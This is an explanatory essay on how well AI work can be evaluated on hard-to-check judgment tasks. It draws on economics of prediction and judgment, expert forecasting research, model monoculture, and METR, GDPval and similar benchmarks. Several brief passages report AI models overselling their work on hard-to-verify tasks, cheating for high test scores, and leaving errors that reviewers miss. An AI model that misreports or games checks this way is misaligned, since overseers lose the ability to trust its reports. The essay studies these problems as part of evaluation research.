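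The essay's best-documented case supports its argument less well than it first appears. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a reason for adopters to be slow, but these hospitals had already adopted the tool, in a heavily regulated field, on the basis of an invalid test.

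Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their argument without giving up its core. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A more capable model, for example, does not shorten a hospital's approval process. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor add that attackers can do harm without waiting for slow organizational adoption. An employee who quietly pastes a strategy question into a chatbot also bypasses that process.

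Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold both halves of the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of that transformation. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

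### Why better tools might raise the value of judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give a reason for people to stay involved even when AI works well. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016), they divide a decision into parts, including a prediction of what will happen and a judgment about how much each outcome matters. A doctor predicts how a treatment will work, then discusses its risks and side effects with the patient to learn how they feel about them. Cheaper machine prediction replaces human prediction but increases the demand for judgment, because it leads people to make more decisions. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they point out that a forecast of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella.

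Slides by Gans for the Technology Policy Institute (2017) show that this depends on what the judgment is about. Suppose, to use invented figures, that entering Brazil will either earn the water-filter company 100 or lose it 120, with equal chances, while staying at home earns nothing. Entry loses 10 on average, so without a forecast the company stays at home. If an experienced manager discovers a hidden cost of 150, that decision doesn't change. With a perfect forecast, the company prepares to enter half the time, expecting to gain 100. The manager's discovery then shows that entry would lose 50, and stopping it saves the company that amount.

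If the manager instead finds a hidden benefit of 30, the result reverses. Without a forecast, the benefit raises the average from a loss of 10 to a gain of 20, so the company enters. With a perfect forecast, the benefit doesn't change the decision, because the company enters in the good case and stays out in the bad one with or without it. Better prediction therefore makes people who can spot hidden costs more valuable and people who can spot hidden benefits less valuable. This supports the idea that AI advice increases the demand for skeptical reviewers.

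The economists' later work is more guarded. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, find that prediction and judgment support each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult, and that the outcome in complex settings depends heavily on whether better prediction makes automatic decisions possible. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, conclude that tools for thinking always add to the value of seeing where to start or improve a process, but not necessarily to the value of knowing which action to take in a given situation, which is closer to what the directors do when they approve a memo. The early argument also assumed that machines supply only predictions, whereas the Brazil memo recommends going ahead and so already includes a judgment, from a person or the model, about which risks are worth taking.

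### What the view predicts

If both halves of this view are right, AI should improve more slowly at tasks that are hard to check, and organizations should keep it in an assisting role on those tasks for longer. For example, they would probably delegate legal research before legal strategy. Most jobs mix easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, which would slow the automation of whole jobs. If AI does the checkable half of a job a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job gets done only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology. They report that AI agents produced two papers for them and that expert reviewers rejected both.

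Hard checking can make training difficult without making adopters careful, in which case organizations will rely on AI for the work it does worst. Adopters can also insist on proof even when training turns out to be easy, and good systems will then go unused while people argue about how to test them.

### Skills that carry over

The main objection to verifier's law is that a model may learn general skills from checkable tasks and apply them to the rest. When Patel suggested that Amodei's emphasis on verification showed that he did not believe this, Amodei replied that "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks was already happening. He compares this to early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of literary texts and did not do well on other kinds of writing, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sweep of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning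 to generalize more broadly in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

GPT-2 could learn from any essays, legal arguments and business plans in its training text, because a program can always check a guess at the next word. Training on verifiable rewards cannot broaden in this way to tasks that have no check, which weakens the comparison. Still, some habits that help with code, such as noticing a contradiction or giving up on a bad approach, should also help with a market-entry memo. Measuring how much they help requires some way of grading the memos.

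If skills do carry over to hard-to-check tasks, AI can become good at strategy before anyone has found a way to score it. Developers would then have a capable system but no more proof of its quality than before, so they could not rely on slow training to leave time to build tests.

### Buyers who cannot see what is missing

The adoption half assumes that adopters notice when proof is lacking, or at least notice the errors. A buyer who can't judge advice may not notice that it is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this in their essay, where they write that market failures are common without regulation because consumers struggle to assess product safety. They point out that the market for self-driving cars has rewarded caution. Waymo, which had a strong safety record, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But a car crash is visible at once,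 whereas the flaws in a market-entry memo may go unnoticed for three years, and no regulator licenses such memos.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. So delegation alone is poor evidence that an adopter has confirmed that the machine performs well.

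Buyers who know that they cannot judge the work might still hold back from automating it. They could keep paying a consultant whose reputation they trust, or insist that a named person take responsibility for the decision. The view therefore depends on buyers knowing that they cannot judge the work, which is least likely where the output is fluent and the directors have read enough strategy memos to feel sure they can recognize a good one.

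## The view that evaluation is good enough already

Some people think the difficulty of judging work such as strategy is less serious than supporters of the first two views do. They argue that judging work is much easier than doing it, that it becomes clear over time whether most advice was good, and that nobody measured human experts properly either.

### Judging and doing

Leike gives the fullest version of the first argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Football fans can tell which team is ahead without being able to play. Someone choosing between two smartphones can compare their feel and battery life without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be "essentially random" if these judgments did not work.

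In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano makes the broader claim that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Christiano presents this as practical experience and does not argue for it. If Christiano is right and the claim extends to strategy, the directors of the water-filter company only need to recognize a good market-entry memo, even if they couldn't write one.

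Leike's most specific evidence concerns academic papers. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. But the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. At 77 percent agreement, each committee would reject nearly half the papers the other accepted. The reviewers agree more often than chance, with about a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper, but this doesn't show that they can recognize good science. Leike accepts this and limits the claim to writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

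Leike also lists exceptions, and strategy advice is more like them than like smartphones. People who buy nutritional supplements have no laboratory to test them in, so they can only see how they feel after taking them, and many poor products are sold. Leike is also unsure how much easier checking is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't run code because it might be malicious, they may find it easier to rewrite it than to find a hidden flaw. The directors have a similar problem because they can't try out Brazil before they decide. In the 2023 talk on supervising AI, Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

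Checking work may take too long to be practical, even when it is easier than doing the work. If a memo takes 1,000 hours to write and 400 to check, few boards will pay for the check.

### A flaw that buyers do not notice

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people often misjudge even the things they own. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that close research into a random household object would usually reveal defects the owner never noticed and would have paid to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a defect that doesn't affect sales. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to have unnoticed defects too, because people won't know what to look for.

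Wentworth's main example is a portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine takes air from the room, uses it to carry away heat, and blows it out of the window. Hot outdoor air then leaks into the building to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air instead, and would add at most about $20 to a price of $300 to $500. Buyers feel cool air coming out of the machine and don't notice the hot air leaking in elsewhere.

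Christiano thought the flaw was smaller than Wentworth claimed, so Wentworth announced a test in *Preregistration* (2022). Wentworth predicted that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50 percent, and Christiano predicted 33 to 43 percent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the cardboard hose Wentworth attached increased the difference by only 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent on high.

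Wentworth then looked at the control test. With the machine off, the room was already 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighboring rooms were cool, so much of the difference in the main test was not due to the machine. Compared with the control, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two with the fan on high, which suggests that the second hose roughly doubles the cooling, as Wentworth had originally guessed. Wentworth tells readers to be suspicious of this analysis, which was not part of the announced plan. One commenter objected that even with one hose, the machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is as cool as most people want.

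Wentworth had thermometers, a result within hours and a reasonable measure chosen in advance, but he still measured mostly the wrong thing. The directors have no comparable instrument for measuring strategy. But the commenter's point also counts against Wentworth, because people can judge a product well enough for their purposes without finding every flaw in it.

In the comments on Wentworth's 2024 post, a critic objects that "verification is easy" is a different claim from "verification is easier than generation". A refrigerator may have hidden defects, but most people will still get a better one by choosing from a shop than by building their own. The reply is that a single property can rule out delegation if it is both essential and hard to verify, as the demand forecast is in the Brazil memo.

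Training may also make AI work harder to judge than a refrigerator. Christiano's warning about chasing scores applies to human approval too, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after training to be the ones human reviewers miss. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt writes that AI systems oversell their work mostly on tasks that are difficult or that a program can't easily check. The work's appearance is therefore least reliable on tasks where reviewers have little else to judge it by.

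Leike hopes AI can help reviewers, for example by pointing to a suspected bug that a person can confirm. But he reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite spending much of 2025 on them. He is still optimistic about alignment as a whole, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many other areas.

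### Letting outcomes decide

Much work that nobody can check today can be checked later. For example, a sales forecast for Brazil can be compared with actual sales. Organizations therefore may not need to test AI before they use it, because using it will show how well it performs.

The history of science partly supports this view. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists have often been wrong about which ideas were promising, but physics advanced because they kept testing ideas and discarding the ones that failed. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where researchers find it harder to test their hypotheses with confidence.

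For the same process to work on business advice, the company has to keep the original memo, its date, the name of the model that wrote it, and forecasts specific enough to check against results. "A 70 percent chance of at least $6 million in sales in the third year" is specific enough, while "demand for clean water will grow" could fit almost any result. The company should also keep the memos it rejects. If it decides against entering Brazil, it can still find out whether the market there grew as the memo predicted.

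Someone also has to trace the outcome to the advice. In the comments on the 2024 post, Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their parts correctly. It fails, and the person who made one connector can't tell whether the connector was to blame. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, the product works 37 percent of the time, but a failure raises the chance that any particular person made a mistake to only about 1.6 percent. A failed market entry is similar, since the company may have followed good advice and then hired the wrong distributor or set the wrong price.

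Finally, the company needs a comparison group. A 60 percent success rate for the market entries that AI recommends could be excellent or poor, depending on how often similar companies succeed with other advice. Companies might also use AI mainly for easy decisions, which would bias the comparison. The best way to prevent this is to choose at random which decisions the AI advises on. But with the earlier success rates of 60 percent for good advice and 45 percent for poor, researchers would need about 170 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Many companies would therefore have to pool their records.

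A supermarket chain that uses AI to predict demand is in a much better position. It makes thousands of forecasts, learns the results within weeks and can leave some products to its human planners. Using the AI there also evaluates it, provided someone looks at the results. Wentworth doubts that repeated use will fix hidden flaws, because people have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Owners of one-hose air conditioners can use them for years without discovering what is wrong.

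Even when all this works, the evaluation comes after the AI is already in use. The argument is therefore only that evaluation catches up after deployment, whatever harm people suffer in the meantime.

### The experts nobody measured

Without AI, the directors would probably have hired a consultant whose advice nobody had tested either. Such advice has what the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni call "credence" qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use (*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, 1973). Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so can't tell whether the operation was necessary. A smartphone's battery life isn't a credence quality, because the owner soon discovers it.

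Sellers of such services can exploit their customers' ignorance. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites studies of experts overcharging or cheating customers in repair work, medicine, financial advice and transport. Honest experts can also be wrong, and their clients may never find out.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the chances of future events, and followed the results for about two decades. The experts showed little sign of forecasting better than well-read people outside their specialty, or much better than chance, and simple rules that extended past trends did better. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to do worse, so their audiences had apparently not been rewarding accuracy.

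Some expertise is stronger than this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, a skeptic about expert judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' skilled intuitions, agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, but people who forecast distant political events have few reliable clues and little useful feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

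This partly supports the third argument. Slow, unclear outcomes make AI hard to evaluate, but they also make it hard for human experts to learn. So some of the tasks on which AI is hardest to evaluate are also the ones on which human experts are weakest. If the consultant's country recommendations are little better than chance, the company risks little by replacing them with cheaper ones from an AI system.

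But someone has to measure whether the AI is "no worse than the human." If nobody knows how good the consultant is, nobody knows whether the AI matches the consultant. The comparison is a good reason not to demand perfection from AI, but it doesn't justify skipping the trial with fifty past market entries, which would test the consultants as well.

### The same mistake everywhere

A popular model can give the same bad advice to everyone who uses it, while a consultant's mistakes affect only that consultant's clients. Suppose 100 similar companies are deciding whether to enter Brazil, and every adviser has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If each company hires a different consultant and the consultants' errors are independent, about 20 companies get bad advice, and they can learn from the other 80. If all 100 follow the same answer from one model, there is an 80 percent chance that none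 gets bad advice and a 20 percent chance that all of them do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no company has made the better choice, so there is no comparison group, which the argument from later outcomes depends on.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formally showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent evaluators would.

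Using several companies' models may help only a little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. If three models have errors of similar size and a correlation of 0.78, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15 percent, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent.

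These correlations do not prove that the models share a defect. Some of the answers may have been in their training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can also agree more often than expected by chance because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Human forecasters would also have made similar mistakes about events that surprised everyone. To find out whether AI errors are unusually alike, researchers need to compare them with human errors on the same questions.

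AI mistakes can also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that builds a test for hidden scheming in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model could infer what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Experience of catching human mistakes may therefore be less useful for checking AI than it seems.

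Users of one model can share the cost of a trial, while a trial of 100 consultants costs far more per client. A developer who finds an error in the model can also try to correct it in every copy. These advantages weaken the case for accepting an untested model just because the human alternative was also untested.

### Licenses and liability

Society also has ways of controlling experts whose individual decisions it can't check. Doctors train under supervision, pass examinations, and can lose their licenses or face lawsuits. These safeguards screen out some incompetent people and give practicing doctors a reason to be careful, though they don't show whether a particular operation was necessary. An AI system that passes a medical examination has met only part of this standard, because the examination was designed for people who also complete supervised practice.

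Erlei's experiments suggest that liability is especially important. In each market, a customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knows which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Solving a problem is worth 10 to the customer. Honest treatment therefore creates an average value of 6 per customer after costs, but giving everyone the cheap treatment creates only 3, because half of the customers still have their problem.

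Making experts liable for solving the problem made the markets more efficient, but letting customers see which treatment they received did not, because they still didn't know which one they needed. Without liability, markets with only AI customers and AI experts produced no successful transactions. Human experts were more honest than they would have been if they were purely self-interested, and human customers were less willing to approach AI experts than human ones. A director who can see every source behind the Brazil memo is in much the same position as the customer who can see the treatment, since the sources don't show whether Brazil was the right choice.

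The results do not all favor human experts. Markets did better when human experts could delegate to an AI and choose its goals, and customers could see those goals, than when there were only human experts. Many experts chose goals that favored efficiency over their own profit, and customers preferred them. These were simple one-round games, so they left out reputation, which helps keep many real advisers honest.

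Licensing and liability also protect some clients much better than others. A surgeon needs a license, but a strategy consultant usually doesn't, and a company that loses money in Brazil would struggle to prove that the consultant's advice was negligent. So the comparison with unmeasured humans is more persuasive for strategy than for surgery, though the directors still can't use it to decide whose advice to take.

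## What tests show about judgment tasks, and how hard such tests are to build

Amodei expects skills that AI learns on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Testing this requires grading the same models on both kinds of task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did some of this grading in November 2026. It found very fast progress on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment, though they are improving on those too.

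### Time horizons

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written like this:

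Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. Its chance of success is 50 percent on an 8-hour task, 80 percent on a 2-hour task and 20 percent on a 32-hour task. With a steeper slope, the model would be almost certain to succeed on short tasks and almost certain to fail on long ones.

The curve describes an average over many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the time horizon can't tell which of these groups a given task belongs to.

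Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. They found time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

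The 27-hour result doesn't show that a model can write a good market-entry memo, even though a consultant might spend that long on one. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. It warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

To test judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. A model that does this well has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a test might mislead. The same skill would be the most useful one for evaluating AI on hard-to-verify work.

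Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These claims are hard to reconcile because the article doesn't explain what the bar is, but both could be true if a design can pass the bar without being one METR would use. By this account, models have improved a lot in a year, but the newest are still not clearly good at designing evaluations.

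METR's researchers could judge from the design alone whether a test looked sensible and whether they would want to run it, but not whether its scores would predict how AI behaves in real use. Even a favorable grade would therefore have been only a proxy for the test's predictive value.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. A model that is poor at judging arguments may not notice a weak one in a strategy memo, which would limit how much it can help reviewers.

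The contrast also appears within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An AI writing the Brazil memo could make the same mistake by calculating the import duty to the cent and giving little attention to demand.

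These results suggest that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to judgment tasks. They can't show how much, because developers also train models on open-ended work, using human ratings and other AI models as graders. Better evaluation designs might come mostly from that training rather than from practice at code. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train a copy of a model only on checkable tasks and compare its judgment before and after.

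### Passing tests and being usable

Even in programming, automatic tests miss some qualities of the work. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its code with tests that the maintainers had written and the agent could not see.

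The agent's code passed those tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

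The finding that none of the 15 submissions was usable is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of them had passed the tests. Even if half of all code that passed were usable, four passing submissions would all be unusable about 6 percent of the time. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and better tools might have improved the basic agent METR used.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so its results are weak evidence of how often today's models produce usable code. METR thought at the time that models might be improving at documentation and code quality as fast as at writing the functions themselves, but from a lower starting point.

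More recent evidence from inside an AI company still shows a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, reported that the company's models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to do and to verify, according to Newsroom America. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

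Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work must come from things other than the difficulty of checking, perhaps the size of the existing code or knowledge that employees have and the agents lack. Engineers can test inference code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's, but the agents usually failed at work on it.

The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. For the same models, Naam finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style estimate for the strongest models of early September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This implies that OpenAI's agents were dependable only on real tasks of about 12 minutes.

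That is compatible with completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In the formula above, a time horizon of about 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.57 roughly reproduce both results. Such an agent is useful to a researcher who checks its work, since it often finishes a long job. It would be a poor choice for delegation because it also fails fairly often on half-hour jobs.

But the ratio of 33 probably overstates the gap. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks, not from time horizons METR had measured. METR's human testers also come to each task with little background. If they take four times as long as an employee who knows the project, the ratio shrinks to about 8. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks employees set may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, even an agent that succeeds at all the rest will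 only just reach 80 percent.

### Tests of broader office work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the broader tests, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, keeping those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. They wrote two realistic examples of each task and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them. The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

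A score of 7 means a manager would find the answer "minimally sufficient" without edits. By this standard, models succeeded on about half of three-to-four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Average success ranged from 47 percent in legal work to 73 percent in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

The success rate depends heavily on the standard. Across all the models, the fitted curves put the chance of an at least minimally sufficient answer to a one-hour task at about 63 percent. The chance falls to about 52 percent for an answer that is at least average and about 28 percent for a superior one. A minimally sufficient answer may be enough for a routine letter, but a company choosing which country to enter usually wants a better one.

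The chance of a sufficient answer also fell surprisingly slowly as tasks became longer, by about 8 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues contrast this "rising tide" with METR's steeper curve, where models that fail at tasks of a given length soon succeed at them. They suggest that METR's tasks may contain more steps that depend on one another.

Another possible explanation is that graders miss more errors in longer work. Suppose models actually succeed on 70 percent of short tasks and 40 percent of long ones, and graders wrongly approve 5 percent of failures on short tasks but 35 percent on long ones. The measured success rates would be 71.5 percent and 61 percent, so a 30-point gap would appear to be only about 10 points. Comparing the ratings with a much slower and more thorough review of the same answers would test this.

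When success rates decline slowly with task length, even a modest rise in them also makes time horizons grow quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's figure. Over the same period of progress, the failure rate on tasks of a given length took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. With a decline this slow, a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate is enough to double the time horizon.

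Two tests from 2025 compared AI work with finished work by professionals. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, and experts in each occupation compared the two versions without knowing which was the AI's. When OpenAI published the test, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's a little under half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and at launch the best agent's work met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

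Within about a month, then, AI looked nearly as good as professionals on one test and almost useless on another. The models tested were much weaker than today's, but the gap between the scores is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from either test. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while many freelance projects take longer and require several kinds of software.

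The graders in all these tests saw different things:

| Test | Grader | What the grader judged | What the grader could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon tasks | Mostly programs | Whether the result met fixed criteria | Anything the criteria left out |
| AI-designed evaluations | Evaluation researchers | Whether the design was useful | Whether its scores would predict real behavior |
| Open-source code, 2025 | Hidden tests, then human reviewers | Correct results, then documentation and quality | Problems in later use |
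| Job tasks rated by workers | People with experience of the job | Whether a manager would accept the answer | Whether the answer would have worked |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | Which of two pieces of work was better | What would have followed from using either |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | Whether a client would accept the work | Whether the client would have stayed satisfied |

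The missing information may not matter much for an animation, since a client who likes it has most of what they paid for, but it is nearly everything directors want to know about a market-entry memo. None of these tests compared advice with what happened to a company that followed it.

### What a good test costs

Comparing AI systems with people is expensive. If three specialists attempt each task at $100 an hour each, a 27-hour task costs $8,100 before any AI system has tried it. METR says testing one model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether it cheated to get a high score.

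High reliability is especially expensive to establish. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time. This is partly because a model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on many fewer tasks would be weak evidence that a model fails less often than that. At $8,100 each, 300 tasks would cost about $2.4 million. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of errors. If mistakes made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and no model would seem to reach 99 percent at any length.

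Judgment tasks are also hard to test because experts disagree. Suppose each grader gives the wrong verdict 15 percent of the time, at random. A perfect model would score 85 percent, and one that was right half the time would still score 50 percent, so the gap would shrink from 50 points to 35. A majority vote of five graders would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time, but would cost five times as much. It also would not correct errors that the graders share, such as the physicists' belief in the aether.

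A test can also become too easy within months. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite had 31 tasks expected to take a person at least 8 hours, up from 14. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, its 38 hardest software tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

When a model passes nearly every task, its time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative analysis. However, it also found that plausible errors in the human times could move the time horizons by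 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend on these tasks is therefore more reliable than any one model's time horizon.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

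A test of judgment can have the opposite problem, where every model fails. If METR had recorded only whether it would use each AI-designed evaluation, and the answer had always been no, this year's models would have looked no better than last year's. A scale with several grades can show progress even before the models' work is good enough to use, but someone has to apply it consistently from year to year.

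Outside testers also depend on what developers tell them. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew of earlier models and trends. It ran only a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) again relied partly on Anthropic's information when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks. The public often sees less than the testers do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

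### A few realistic jobs

Some researchers respond to these costs with "open-world" evaluations, in which they give AI a few long, realistic jobs and study closely what it does. The two AI-written papers that expert reviewers rejected for Kapoor and Narayanan came from an experiment of roughly this kind.

Organizations can also test AI on their own work. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. An employer that tests AI this way knows what the work is for, which an outside grader often has to guess. But Epoch's work is research and writing about AI, and a model that falls short there might be good enough for a different employer.

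A test with only a few tasks gives a very uncertain success rate. For example, a system that succeeds half the time will fail two tasks in a row a quarter of the time. Small tests are more useful for finding out why a system fails than how often. METR noticed from a single open-ended task that Claude Mythos 5 was choosing poor measures of success, which a pass rate over hundreds of coding tasks would not have revealed. A single success also proves that AI can do a job, provided nobody helped with the difficult parts.

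The water-filter company could run a test like this before asking the AI about Brazil. It could give the AI the files from three countries the company entered years ago, with the results removed, and compare the recommendations with what its managers now know. Three cases would be too few to establish a success rate, and the AI's training data might include the outcomes. But the directors would learn whether the AI's questions covered the things that turned out to matter.

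### Whether the gap is closing

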